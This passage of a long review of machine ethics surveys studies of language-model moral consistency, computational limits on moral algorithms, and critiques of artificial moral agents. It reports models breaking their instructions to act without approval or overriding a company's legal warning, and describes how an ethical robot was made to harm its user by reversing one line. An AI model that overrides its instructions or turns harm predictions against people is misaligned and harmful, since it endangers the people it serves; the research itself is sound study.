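People picked additions at almost the same rate whoever had written them, but models picked an addition twice as often when GPT-5 had written it. This was as true of models from other companies as of GPT-5 itself. Choi and colleagues do not claim that authorship caused the difference, because the two sets of additions belonged to different dilemmas. Newer models have also overtaken the ones they tested. If the effect is real, a hospital that used one model to draft options and another to choose between them would get a less independent check than it expected.

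### The same case in other words

Penn State's researchers count a chatbot's refusal to waver as a fault. In a test of consistency, the same behaviour earns a high score. Libert and colleagues built their main experiment on the idea that no one needs to know the right answer to see that a model has no settled one. They wrote three scenarios in which an AI agent must act or hold back, and in which either choice is defensible:

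- **Chemical spill.** A monitoring agent detects a leak. An engineer asks it to enter a code that would start an intervention, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval.
- **Smart home.** A support agent can recommend a dearer plan to a confused elderly customer who has already turned one down because of the cost.
- **Financial service.** A prospective customer asks about data policies. The agent may answer directly, but the company would rather it sent a link.

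Libert and colleagues gave each scenario five wordings, all with the same morally relevant facts, and five levels of stakes. The spill, for instance, ranged from a contained leak to one that would poison a nature reserve and a nearby school. They ran every combination 100 times. They also wrote versions with an extra fact that resolved the dilemma, such as the manager's permission to intervene, and ran those 20 times each. In all, each of the nine models made 10,500 choices.

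From these choices they calculated four scores. In the formulas, *p* is the share of runs in which the model acts.

- **Stability** is 1 if rewording never changes *p*, and falls as the wordings produce more varied results.
- **Monotonicity** is the net change in *p* from the lowest stakes to the highest, divided by the total of all its movements up and down. If *p* goes from 10% to 40%, 30%, 60% and 80%, the score is 70 ÷ 90 = 0.78, before a correction for chance.
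- **Decisiveness** is 1 − 4 × the average of *p*(1 − *p*). It is 1 for a model that always makes the same choice at a given level and 0 for one that splits evenly.
- **Pareto viability** is 2*c* − 1, where *c* is the share of correct choices in the resolved versions.

The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. The table gives results for five of the models. The last column shows the largest gap in *p* between two wordings at the same level of stakes.

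| Model | Chemical spill | Financial service | Smart home | Average | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 88 points |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 55 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 99 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 77 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 97 points |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap of 99 points means that it nearly always acted under one wording and almost never under another, although no morally relevant fact had changed. Eight of the nine models had at least one gap of more than 50 points. Doing well in one scenario did not predict doing well in another. Gemini, for example, scored 0.99 in one scenario and 0.21 in another.

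The scores don't favour any particular answer. In the financial scenario, Claude almost always told the customer what she wanted to know and Kimi usually followed the company's preference, yet they got nearly the same score. But rigid models can also score well. Several smaller models scored close to 1 on the chemical spill by doing what the engineer asked however little was at stake, even when that meant breaking their instructions over a contained leak. Libert and colleagues recognise this problem and advise against using the score as a reward in training.

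They conclude that developers cannot currently align agents like these with human values in a meaningful way. Three scripted scenarios are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. A model that switches between two defensible choices is unpredictable, but not necessarily wrong. The resolved versions better show whether a model gets clear cases right. In the financial scenario, GPT-5.4 chose correctly in every resolved version, though it wavered in the ambiguous ones. Claude's score of 0.43 means that it was right only about 72% of the time. It sometimes insisted on giving details from the company's documents even after the legal team had warned that the documents contained errors and the customer had said she would rather read the policy online.

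Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since. It is still unclear whether these models' answers change less when a dilemma is reworded, and finding out would require testing more than one wording.

Asking a model to make a choice repeatedly can change its answer as much as rewording the question. In *TPvG*, Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026) present a set of tests, which they call a moral decision framework, rather than a procedure for models to follow. They adapted an experiment in which people could keep a sum of money or spend it to weaken electric shocks to someone else. They gave eleven models five text versions of this choice. In two versions, they asked once what the model would do. In the other three, they asked how much it would spend on each of a series of trials.

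The models kept an average of £0.36 and £0.55 in the one-off versions. They kept an average of £7.28 and £7.31 in the first two repeated versions, and £4.86 in the last, which described how the other person's hand moved after each shock. GPT-4o went from keeping nothing to keeping £8.14 as soon as the choice was repeated. Only two models, both from the Qwen family, kept no money in any version.

People also kept more when they had to choose repeatedly, so the shift is not unique to machines. Unlike "what would you choose to do?", the question "how much do you choose to spend?" invites an amount in between, which may explain part of the shift. The models tested, which included Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, are well behind today's, but the design flaw that the experiment exposes is still common. A care robot faces refusals day after day, and a test with a single refusal may not predict how it will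 respond to later ones.

### Listing reasons and weighing them

Language models look better in studies of the reasons they give. The MoReBench benchmark pairs moral dilemmas with rubrics, which are checklists written by philosophers of the points a good analysis should make. Even the best models missed many of these points when they analysed a case. Zhu and Lazar suspected that the comparison was unfair, because the philosophers had set out to list every consideration and the models had not. They therefore asked the models to write rubrics too, and had another language model check how many of the philosophers' points appeared in them.

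| Model | Points covered in its own rubrics | Points covered in its analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |

The models also raised considerations that the philosophers had left out. In 100 cases chosen to favour the philosophers, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 considerations that appeared only in the rubrics of the eleven models they compared, and 2,542 that appeared only in the human rubrics. They also report that 44% of the human rubrics broke the benchmark's requirement to be general, and that rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

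This is good evidence that earlier tests understated what models know about moral considerations, but weaker evidence that models can weigh them. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and old model, covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, so listing considerations thoroughly can't be what separates a good moral reasoner from a poor one. Zhu and Lazar themselves say that moral reasoning is not a matter of listing as many considerations as possible, and that organising them into a sound answer is a different task.

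GPT-5.4 named 88% of the philosophers' points in this study but had the lowest average score for coherent choices in Libert and colleagues' experiment. These results are compatible because a model can list autonomy, privacy and the risk of harm every time a patient refuses a dose, and still choose between them based on the wording of the nurse's note. Snoswell and colleagues call this general gap a "capability overhang", in which a model's moral understanding far exceeds its moral behaviour, and they hope that better tests will help developers train it away.

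### Adding a procedure to the prompt

One way to close the gap is to put some of the missing procedure back. Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, do this with a prompt alone. Before it answers, the model has to write a short first-person story in five parts:

1. Describe the protagonist and what that person knows.
2. List everyone with a stake in the decision and what each stands to gain or lose.
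3. Follow each option's consequences at least two steps ahead for each of them.
4. State what remains uncertain.
5. Commit to a decision and explain why it is better than the alternatives.

They compared the five steps with the usual instruction to think step by step, using 100 everyday dilemmas and four models: GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast. With the usual instruction, 15% to 31% of answers named at most one affected party, and 50% to 72% expressed no uncertainty. With the five steps, about 1% or less of each model's answers named at most one party, and 1% to 24% expressed no uncertainty. In one dilemma about a project manager whose colleague has fallen ill, the answer produced with the usual instruction discussed only the colleague, while the five-step answer also discussed the rest of the team, the manager's superiors and the customers.

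The five-step answers were five to seven times as long, so they had more room to name people and doubts. Cooper and Velásquez checked this with a wordier version of the usual instruction, and three of the four models still named more people and doubts when they followed the five steps. But a statistical adjustment for length removed the advantage for both Claude models.

The larger problem is that the scores count affected people and uncertainties, which the prompt tells models to identify. The experiment therefore shows that models follow the instruction, which is useful to anyone who has to review their decisions, but not that they decide better. The fifth step tells the model to commit to an option but gives no method for comparing the options, so the model must still do the hardest part of resolving a dilemma on its own.

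Cooper and Velásquez also extended the method to a group. Each of three copies of a model represents one party, such as the person deciding or the person most affected. After the copies debate, a moderator drafts a proposal that incorporates their requests, and they vote on it. In the first set of scenarios, all three accepted the proposal 95% of the time. But a model's vote on behalf of a patient is no substitute for the patient's consent, so the method seems better suited to finding objections than to settling them.

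### Logic, arguments and self-made rewards

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, combined language models with formal logic. They wanted to train a model on real conflicts, with no easy compromise for it to fall back on, so they had a language model extract 185 candidate dilemmas from four classic novels. The model translated each into a description of the situation, P, and two duties, D₁ and D₂. A solver, a program that checks whether logical statements can all be true together, then tested three conditions:

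- P and D₁ can both hold.
- P and D₂ can both hold.
- P, D₁ and D₂ cannot all hold.

Of the 185 candidates, 156 passed. The refused dose would pass if D₁ were "notify the doctor" and D₂ were "do not notify the doctor". Socrates' borrowed weapon would also pass, although everyone agrees that the borrower should not return it. The solver confirms that two duties conflict, but it cannot help resolve the conflict because the encoding cannot express that one duty outweighs the other. It also checks only the translation of the story, so it would miss any compromise that the translation left out. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that weighted constraints could represent stronger and weaker duties, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

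One approach to resolving dilemmas trains a model to argue, on the theory that a model that argues well will also judge well. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight answers to each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned theory, such as utilitarianism or Kantian ethics. The same model then compared the answers in pairs, and training rewarded the answers that won. The model judged every pair in both orders, and a preference that changed with the order counted as a tie. On arguments written by people, it picked the one that human raters preferred 78.5% of the time when its preference was the same in both orders.

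After training, the model used "must" and "should" much more often and "because" less often. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested it on three sets of moral questions that were not in its training data.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, from both sides of a dispute | 45.3% | 44.0% |
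| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The first two rows show large gains in consistency and directness. The other rows, which measure the quality of the model's judgement, stayed flat or got slightly worse. Testing only the order of the options would have made the training look successful. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also gave the untrained model four worked examples in its prompt. Its verdicts then changed with the order of the options only 2.1% of the time, and it sided with the storyteller much less, but it accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases.

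These results come from one small model, so a larger one might respond differently, and each version of the training ran only once. The model also scored its own acceptance of framing, though a larger judge model found a rise too. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A model rewarded for reaching a verdict must base it on some premises, and the easiest to use are those already in the prompt. If a tired nurse writes that a patient "is just being difficult", a robot trained this way may decide more firmly what to do about a difficult patient, without first checking whether the description is true.

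## Are algorithmic agents more reliable and predictable than people?

Language models can change their answer when someone rewords a dilemma, so nobody should assume that machines are consistent. Advocates of moral algorithms usually have explicit procedures in mind, however, and they compare these with human beings. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People miscalculate, favour those close to them and overlook options.
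2. A machine need not do any of these things.
3. Therefore a machine will choose better than a person, and more consistently.

Evidence supports the claim about people. Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, describes experiments in which irrelevant conditions affected moral judgement. A distracting task slowed people's utilitarian judgements but not their other ones, and a reminder of their own death made people less likely to give utilitarian answers. If a case has one right answer and a reminder of death changes someone's verdict on it, that person must be wrong at least some of the time, though these experiments don't show which answers were wrong.

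The claim that machines can avoid human faults gives only limited support to a conclusion about how they will behave. They may not avoid those faults in practice, and a machine that does may have faults of its own.

Consistency is also different from reliability. A program with no random steps always gives the same answer to the same input, whether or not the answer is right. Suppose patients refuse medicine for twenty equally common kinds of reason. A nurse handles each kind correctly nine times in ten, while a robot always handles nineteen kinds correctly and always gets the twentieth wrong. The robot is perfectly consistent and more reliable, since it responds correctly in 95% of cases against the nurse's 90%. But a patient who refuses for the twentieth kind of reason gets the wrong response every time, from every copy of the robot, whereas a second nurse would probably correct a colleague's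 mistake. Once somebody notices the robot's error, however, a single correction can fix every copy.

To show that machines are more reliable, researchers would have to give people and machines the same unfamiliar cases and grade both against the same answers. GenEth's 88% agreement with five ethicists does not provide this comparison, because no nurses or drivers took the test.

### Why a machine cannot consider everything

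A machine is guaranteed not to overlook an option only if it checks all of them, and there may be far too many to check. Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, studies this difficulty with computational complexity theory, which measures how the number of steps in a calculation grows with the size of the problem. A problem is tractable if the number of steps grows only polynomially, for example with the square of the problem's size.

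Suppose a care robot can respond to a refusal by asking why, offering the dose with food, reminding the patient later, notifying the doctor, or any combination of these. Four actions give 15 combinations. If the robot can also phone a relative, there are 31, made up of the original 15, the same 15 with the call added, and the call alone. Each further action roughly doubles the number.

Order can matter too. Asking for the reason before notifying the doctor is more respectful than asking afterwards. The table shows how quickly the number of possible plans grows and how long a robot would need to judge them all at a million plans a second.

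| Actions | Combinations | Time | Ordered plans | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | Under a second | 64 | Under a second |
| 5 | 31 | Under a second | 325 | Under a second |
| 10 | 1,023 | Under a second | 9,864,100 | 10 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 1 second | 6.6 × 10¹⁸ | 210,000 years |

Even if the order of the actions doesn't matter, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more actions in the same time.

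The difficulty arises because actions affect one another. Stenseke gives the example of a salad bar where sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple are both delicious but horrible together. If the value of a plan were the sum of the values of its actions, the robot could judge each action separately and keep the good ones, which would take only twenty checks for twenty actions. Limiting plans to at most two actions also helps, because twenty actions then give only 210 combinations, or 400 plans if order matters.

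### Outcomes, rules and learning

The table assumes that the robot knows the outcome of every plan, but a real robot has to predict it. One common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram that links events such as a missed dose, a fever and a hospital stay by their probabilities. Calculating probabilities in these networks, even approximately, is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no polynomial-time algorithm can do it for every network. Some networks are easy, such as a chain in which each event depends only on the one before. Planning is undecidable for a machine that sees only part of its surroundings and looks ahead without limit, which means that no algorithm can solve every instance of the problem.

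Many machine ethics researchers think rules require little computation, because following a rule such as "if X, do Y" can take a single step. Stenseke points out that the rule works only if the machine correctly recognizes that it is facing X, and Y is an appropriate response to every X. The calculation is short because somebody has already gathered that knowledge.

Rules that take account of other people require more work. Checking two actions against five preferences for each of 8 billion people would take 80 billion steps. A computer could do this, but nobody knows all those preferences. It is generally NP-hard to find the set of rules that would benefit everyone most if everyone followed it.

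Reasoning about rules in a formal logic can also be difficult. Bringsjord and colleagues based their proposal for provably ethical robots on John Horty's logic of agency. For part of that logic, no program can determine in every case whether a statement could be true. Stenseke also describes a tractable logic of obligation and permission, but it can express much less. A hospital might therefore have to choose between a code that captures its duties and one that its robots can reason about quickly.

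Stenseke connects learning with virtue ethics, which emphasises good character and the practical wisdom people gain from experience. A machine that learns does most of its computation during training, so it may answer quickly afterwards, but it needs examples and some assumption about how they relate to new cases. Suppose a program must predict whether each of three days will be sunny or rainy. There are eight possible sequences, and if all are equally likely, every method of prediction is right half the time on average. A method can do better only if the weather follows a pattern that the method suits.

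The same point applies to moral examples, and a standard formula in learning theory shows how much the assumptions matter. If one of the rules the machine considers is correct, the number of randomly chosen examples that is enough to learn from is

n = (1 ÷ ε) × ln(H ÷ δ)

Here ε is the error rate the designer will accept, δ is the acceptable chance that learning fails, and H is the number of candidate rules. Suppose each case has twenty yes-or-no features, and the designer accepts a 5% error rate and a 1% chance of failure. If the candidates are only rules that require some features and exclude others, H is 3²⁰, and about 530 examples are enough. If they include every possible rule, the formula gives about 14.5 million examples.

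The narrower search is practical, but it fails if the right moral principle is not on the list. For example, the list would usually omit a principle with two alternative clauses, like the one GenEth first learned for driving. Stenseke concludes that the main problem for moral machine learning is justifying the assumptions that make it work, rather than the amount of computation.

### What the result leaves open

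Stenseke concludes from results like these that perfect moral machines are impossible if P ≠ NP. A perfect machine would find the best answer, by the standards of its moral theory, to every problem it might face, and would do so in a tractable amount of time. But the argument from human error requires only that machines do better than people. People also have limited time and memory, and Stenseke says we might expect AI to outperform them in a range of tasks related to ethical decisions.

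The results also concern problems in general, including the worst cases. A care robot that only has to choose between accepting a refusal, reminding the patient and notifying the doctor can still compare all three acts, though it may misjudge their effects.

For larger problems, a designer can settle for an approximation. Some algorithms guarantee a result within a fixed distance of the best one, but Stenseke warns that the distance can be large. If the best outcome is worth 100, the best approximation might be worth only 50. For some problems, even finding a good approximation is intractable. Deciding how much worse than the best is acceptable is also partly a moral decision that somebody has to make.

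One could object that morality requires only permissible acts, not the best ones. Stenseke answers that finding a permissible act may itself be a hard problem for a program. That is true where permissible acts are rare, but everyday situations usually offer plenty of them, and a program that stops at the first one it finds may finish quickly.

Limits on computation can improve behaviour. Suppose two self-interested players know that they will play a game exactly 100 times, and that each does better in any single round by cheating. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the 99th, and so on back to the first. However, Stenseke cites a proof that cooperation can be stable if the players' memories are too small to count the rounds.

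### Programs that might never stop

Some critics argue that machines face a more basic limit than lack of time. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping otherwise. The checker would be wrong about this program, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

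In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) uses the halting problem to argue against machines that learn their moral principles from examples. He imagines a military drone that has learned to destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. The drone has locked onto an airbase when civilians gather there, so it has to reconsider. If its calculation never ends, it will carry out the strike it had chosen. A "Moral Checking Machine" would have to determine in advance whether the drone will always reach a new decision. Passamonti argues that the halting problem makes such a checker impossible, and that an agent that might fail to decide is not a moral agent.

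Turing's proof does not support this conclusion, because it shows only that no single checker works for every program. A checker might still work for the drone's program. Engineers can prove that many programs stop, such as one that goes through three options once. A typical neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each output, so that calculation always ends, even if nobody can understand the principles the network has learned.

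The designers could also solve the problem with a timer that calls off the strike unless the drone's moral program approves it again within half a second. Passamonti's drone attacks by accident only because its default is to carry on. The timer does not guarantee a good decision, and the designers still make a moral choice when they set the default.

Passamonti himself requires a moral agent to decide within the time available. A calculation that takes a hundred years fails that requirement, as does one that never ends, so meeting the deadline matters more than eventually stopping. He also claims that a human operator would always reach a new decision, but people sometimes freeze in emergencies. Nobody can prove that a particular person never will, so if moral agency required certainty on this point, people would not be moral agents either.

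Passamonti does not settle whether the argument also applies to machines that follow explicit rules. The halting problem applies to every kind of program, so his case against learned principles depends on how hard they are to inspect.

### Can a test identify every moral machine?

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, explains more carefully what such proofs cover. Fox defines a trait as any collection of machines, such as all the moral ones. A trait is semantic if it depends only on what output a machine gives for each input, so two machines that always give the same outputs for the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. It is nontrivial if some machines have it and others don't.

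Fox adapts Rice's 1953 theorem to prove that every nontrivial semantic trait is undecidable, meaning that no single test can correctly sort all possible machines into those that have the trait and those that lack it. A tester may still be able to establish that a particular machine has the trait.

If being moral depended only on outputs, no test could pick out all the moral machines. Fox argues that being moral probably also depends on speed. In his example, a driverless bus carrying twenty schoolchildren has less than a second to choose between going over a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car full of elderly people. A program that takes an hour to choose the least bad option gives the same output as one that takes half a second, but the bus goes over the cliff before the slower program finishes.

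Fox proves that a nontrivial trait with a time limit cannot be semantic, because for any machine that meets the limit, there is a slower machine that gives the same outputs and misses it. Rice's theorem therefore does not show that such a trait is undecidable. The trait may still be undecidable, however, and Fox proves that some traits that depend on a machine's inner workings are. Whether morality is one of them remains open, partly because nobody has defined it precisely enough.

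A designer can make a robot easier to test by limiting both its response time and the set of cases it handles. Suppose a robot must respond to each of 18 kinds of refusal within a second, and earlier cases do not affect its answers. A tester can run it on all 18 and compare its answers with those of ethicists, and the test is sure to finish. But a limited set of cases can still be too large to test in full. There are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of just 20 by 20 dots, far more than any computer could check one by one, so testing a robot on every possible camera image is possible in principle but not in practice.

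### Moral terms that are too strict, too flexible or too unpredictable

Any such test also depends on what words like "harm" and "autonomy" mean. Arvan, in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, argues that designers can handle moral terms in three ways, each with a serious problem:

- **Strict definitions.** The machine applies a fixed definition mechanically, and sometimes does things that most people would consider wrong.
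- **Flexible definitions.** The machine can choose between interpretations, and may find one that justifies something terrible.
- **Learned meanings.** The machine works out what the terms mean from human behaviour. It is likely to copy human failings, and greater abilities could magnify them.

Arvan illustrates the first two with scenes from the film *I, Robot*. After a car crash, a robot rescues a detective instead of a child because the child's chance of survival is slightly lower. Later, a central computer interprets a law against letting humans come to harm as a reason to enslave humans for their own good.

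A designer might reply that the first robot had the wrong principle, and that giving extra weight to children would fix it. Arvan answers that any strict definition would go wrong somewhere, because people do not understand moral terms strictly. This is plausible for a machine that has to deal with every part of life, but less convincing for one with a narrow job. A care home could define a missed dose as a tablet not taken within two hours, and change the definition if it caused trouble.

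Arvan uses GenEth to illustrate the trilemma. He objects that it is unclear which principles ethicists should supply, since moral theorists disagree. Somebody also has to settle what the principles mean. For example, if "imminent harm" in the driving principle means a collision within two seconds, a car will ignore a child three seconds away. If the car can interpret the phrase itself, it might count stress as harm and take control from every nervous driver. If it learns the meaning from drivers who take little care around cyclists, it may do the same.

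These problems affect the scores that GenEth receives more than the principles it learns. Once somebody has scored two acts on each duty, the program's clauses need no interpretation. Ethicists provided the scores during development, but on the road, software would have to derive them from sensor data. The worry about copying human behaviour applies less directly, because GenEth learns from ethicists' considered verdicts rather than from what people do.

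Arvan bases his solution on how people settle the meaning of moral terms. He argues that they use "mental time-travel", imagining possible pasts and futures, as part of a six-step process of negotiation and renegotiation with one another. Suppose a patient tells a nurse, "No more tablets." If she asks him to imagine tomorrow morning, when the pain may be back, she might learn that he was refusing only today's dose. Arvan expects that machines could use a similar process more reliably than people because machines have more processing power.

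Negotiation has the advantage of involving the people affected, and a care robot could easily ask a patient what he meant. But the number of possible futures to imagine grows explosively, as the number of combinations does in planning, so extra processing power may help less than Arvan expects. He also infers a machine's better judgement from its greater abilities, much as the argument from human error does. If the robot only simulates the patient's side of the negotiation, it has to interpret the imagined replies itself, and may again choose convenient interpretations. An observer would also find it hard to predict the outcome of a negotiation.

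### Predicting what a rule will do

Strict definitions make a machine easier to predict, provided that the observer knows what information the machine has. Suppose a patient refuses a dose of medicine, and a care robot is programmed to notify the doctor if missing the dose could cause severe harm, the patient is confused, and the doctor does not already know about the refusal. If a nurse enters whether each condition holds, anyone who knows the rule and the nurse's entries can tell what the robot will do.

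Predicting the robot's behavior is harder if it has to judge the facts from medical records and what it sees and hears. If it is right about each condition 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right about all three conditions roughly 86% of the time. An observer who knows the true facts can then be sure of predicting the robot correctly in only 86% of cases, although some errors will make no difference to what it does. With six conditions, the figure falls to 74%, so adding conditions can make the robot less predictable even if it makes the rule fairer.

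Besides making errors of perception, an algorithmic agent can be hard to predict even when its rule is simple. Winfield's dithering robot followed a very short rule, but an observer would have needed to know almost exactly where those in danger were to predict what it would do.

Designers can make a robot easier to predict by having it display its inputs before it acts. If the screen shows that the robot has classified a patient as confused, the patient or a nurse can see that it is about to call the doctor, and can correct the classification if it is wrong. A nurse's private impression that a patient is confused is much harder to check.

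## Do moral algorithms make machines safer, and do people trust them?

A robot can be consistent and predictable and still do harm, so the claim that moral algorithms make machines safer needs separate evidence. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), van Wynsberghe and Robbins examine six reasons researchers give for building such agents and reject them all.

| Reason for building them | Objection |
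|---|---|
| They are inevitable | A machine can work in a morally charged situation without making the moral decisions |
| They would prevent harm | Ordinary safety features prevent harm without moral reasoning |
| The public must be able to trust machines | A machine only has to be reliable, and trust belongs with the people who design and deploy it |
| They could refuse immoral uses | A machine that overrules its user restricts the user's freedom and may misread the situation |
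| They would reason better than people | There is no agreed standard of moral truth by which to call them better |
| Building them would teach us about human morality | Machines need not reason as people do, and research does not require selling them |

The objection about harm is the most important. A microwave oven that wouldn't start with a cat inside would prevent harm, but nobody would need to call it a moral agent. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that moral language only confuses the issue, because it suggests that the oven makes judgements that its designers made. They want designers to focus on safety and reliability, and they call for a moratorium on selling artificial moral agents.

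In response to the claim that moral machines are inevitable, they distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog works among vulnerable people, but nobody asks it to decide their care. The AI system Corti analyses emergency calls and warns the operator when a caller may be having a heart attack, but the operator decides what to do. If every device that could hurt someone had to reason morally, designers would have to build moral reasoning into almost everything.

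### Is safety engineering enough?

Formosa and Ryan accept that many machines need only be safe. They interpret the critics as saying that designers should build nothing more than implicit ethical agents, such as cash machines. They disagree with the critics about situations where a human has no time to decide, such as when a car must brake or swerve in an emergency. They imagine a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group to maximise happiness. The car's moral reasoning is crude, but engineers could probably build a simple version now.

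They also answer the worry that people will never agree on which ethics to program. They say people agree on a good deal, with broad consensus on the rules of war and the principles of bioethics. This agreement is of limited help, because dilemmas arise when accepted principles conflict. Doctors who all accept both autonomy and beneficence can still disagree about what to do when a patient refuses a dose.

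The machine ethicists who replied in Poulsen and colleagues give different reasons. Susan and Michael Anderson think it inevitable that machines acting on their own will do things that matter ethically, but they deny ever having said that machines must inevitably take over moral roles from people. Adam Poulsen wants care robots to reason about each patient's values, but not surgical robots, because a moral decision in the middle of an operation could injure the patient. Fabio Fossa argues that it depends on the task. If a job requires moral judgement from a person, automating it hands that judgement to a machine. Alan Winfield values the research as science but remains sceptical about using such machines in the real world, where his view is close to the critics'.

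Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, object that people still choose whether to automate the job at all. A government could ban driverless cars or require a human to stay in control, just as the existence of landmines doesn't oblige anyone to lay them or design better ones. This is a good answer to the claim of inevitability, but it doesn't help designers decide what a car already on the road should do.

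Both sides want safe machines, and both hold people responsible for what machines do. They disagree about who should weigh competing harms, and when. The critics want designers to do it beforehand, as with the pill dispenser that sounds an alarm after two missed doses. This works if patients' refusals are much alike. If they vary, a fixed alarm will sometimes override a considered decision and sometimes sound too late. The designers must then either accept those mistakes or enable the machine to distinguish between refusals and respond differently. A machine that does this by weighing harm against autonomy is reasoning morally in a limited sense.

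The dispute is partly about words, but the rest can be tested. A hospital could compare a simple alarm with a robot that weighs duties, and count missed emergencies and needless calls to the doctor. If the alarm did as well as the robot, the critics would be right about that ward.

### A helpful robot with one line changed

Moral reasoning might also add new dangers. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) gave a humanoid robot a version of their ethical layer. A second robot stood in for a person playing a game with two buttons on the floor, one for a reward and one for a penalty. Only the first robot had information about which was which.

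About once a second, the robot used the player's direction of movement to work out which button the player was heading for. It then predicted the results of five actions: doing nothing, going to the left or right button, and pointing to the left or right button. It assumed that the player would go wherever it pointed. For each predicted outcome, the program gave the player and the robot separate scores based on their final distance *d* from the wrong button:

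Score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

With distances in metres, a person standing on the wrong button scores 0.08, and a person a metre away scores almost 1. One line of code determined how the robot used these scores.

| Version | What the robot maximises | Player heads for the right button | Player heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The player's score | Does nothing | Points to the right button |
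| Competitive | Its own score | Goes to the right button itself | Goes to the right button itself |
| Aggressive | Minus the player's score | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

The aggressive robot gained nothing from the player's loss. It needed no new abilities, because the ethical robot could already predict how pointing would affect the player.

The same would be true of any machine that avoids harm by predicting it. Once the machine has ranked its actions from best to worst for a person, anyone who wants to hurt that person need only reverse the ranking. The care robot has to estimate how much harm a missed dose could do in order to decide when to call a doctor, and a robot that has been tampered with could use the same estimate to decide which dose to withhold.

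Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that building ethical robots necessarily makes unethical ones easier to build. Their experiment shows that turning an ethical robot into an unethical one can be trivial, but not how often anyone would do it. It also does not compare ethical robots with ordinary ones, which can be misused too. A robot designed only to avoid collisions also predicts them, and a hostile programmer could make it seek them. The extra danger of an ethical robot comes from knowledge that a merely safe robot might not need. Vanderelst and Winfield expect ethical robots to require a basic understanding of people's weaknesses, desires and emotions, and the better that understanding is, the more harm a manufacturer could do with it.

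They consider one technical safeguard, in which a robot could check its ethical rules against a secure server and shut down if the rules did not match. They doubt that this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and they look instead to law and regulation, with responsibility always resting on humans. A formal proof that the original program obeys its rules would not help, because it does not cover an altered copy.

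Poulsen, one of the machine ethicists who replied to the critics, would let robots make moral decisions only in situations fixed in advance. Another protection is to limit what the robot controls. If a separate dispenser releases each dose on time, a robot whose scores have been reversed cannot withhold a dose, although it could still mislead the patient about it.

### Why a moral machine might not be enough

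The policy researcher Miles Brundage argued in *Limitations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2014) that machine ethics may make good behaviour more likely in some situations but cannot guarantee it. He reasoned that ethics is unsettled, computers have limited time and information, and the world is too complex for a machine to foresee everything. He added that even a complete technical solution would not ensure that intelligent systems were good for society.

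His first point has held up well. Stenseke's later results on computational complexity define the limits on calculation more exactly, and designers who hedge between moral theories still have to choose the theories and the scale. His last point follows partly from the altered robot. Even if engineers knew exactly how to build a moral machine, someone could build a different one or change the first after it left the factory.

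Language models have learned a great deal about morality from text. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) cite growing evidence that more capable models tend to agree better with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to developers' work, such as training on human feedback and having testers try to provoke bad behaviour, so greater intelligence alone may not make models safer. A capable model that never had such training, or that somebody has retrained to remove its effects, does not show the same agreement. Competition could also lead companies to spend less on this work.

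This argument draws on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal. Some philosophers disagree, arguing that greater intelligence should bring better conduct if a clever enough agent could discover moral truths and if grasping them is enough to motivate any rational agent. Brundage's conclusion holds whoever is right about distant superintelligence, because people can now build or modify capable systems that lack the moral training, and machine ethics alone cannot stop them.

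### Whom people say they trust

People can trust an unsafe machine or fail to trust a safe one. Trust is an attitude towards a machine, which people may hold without good reason, and a machine is trustworthy if it deserves that trust. Surveys and experiments can measure trust directly, but trustworthiness depends on how the machine behaves.

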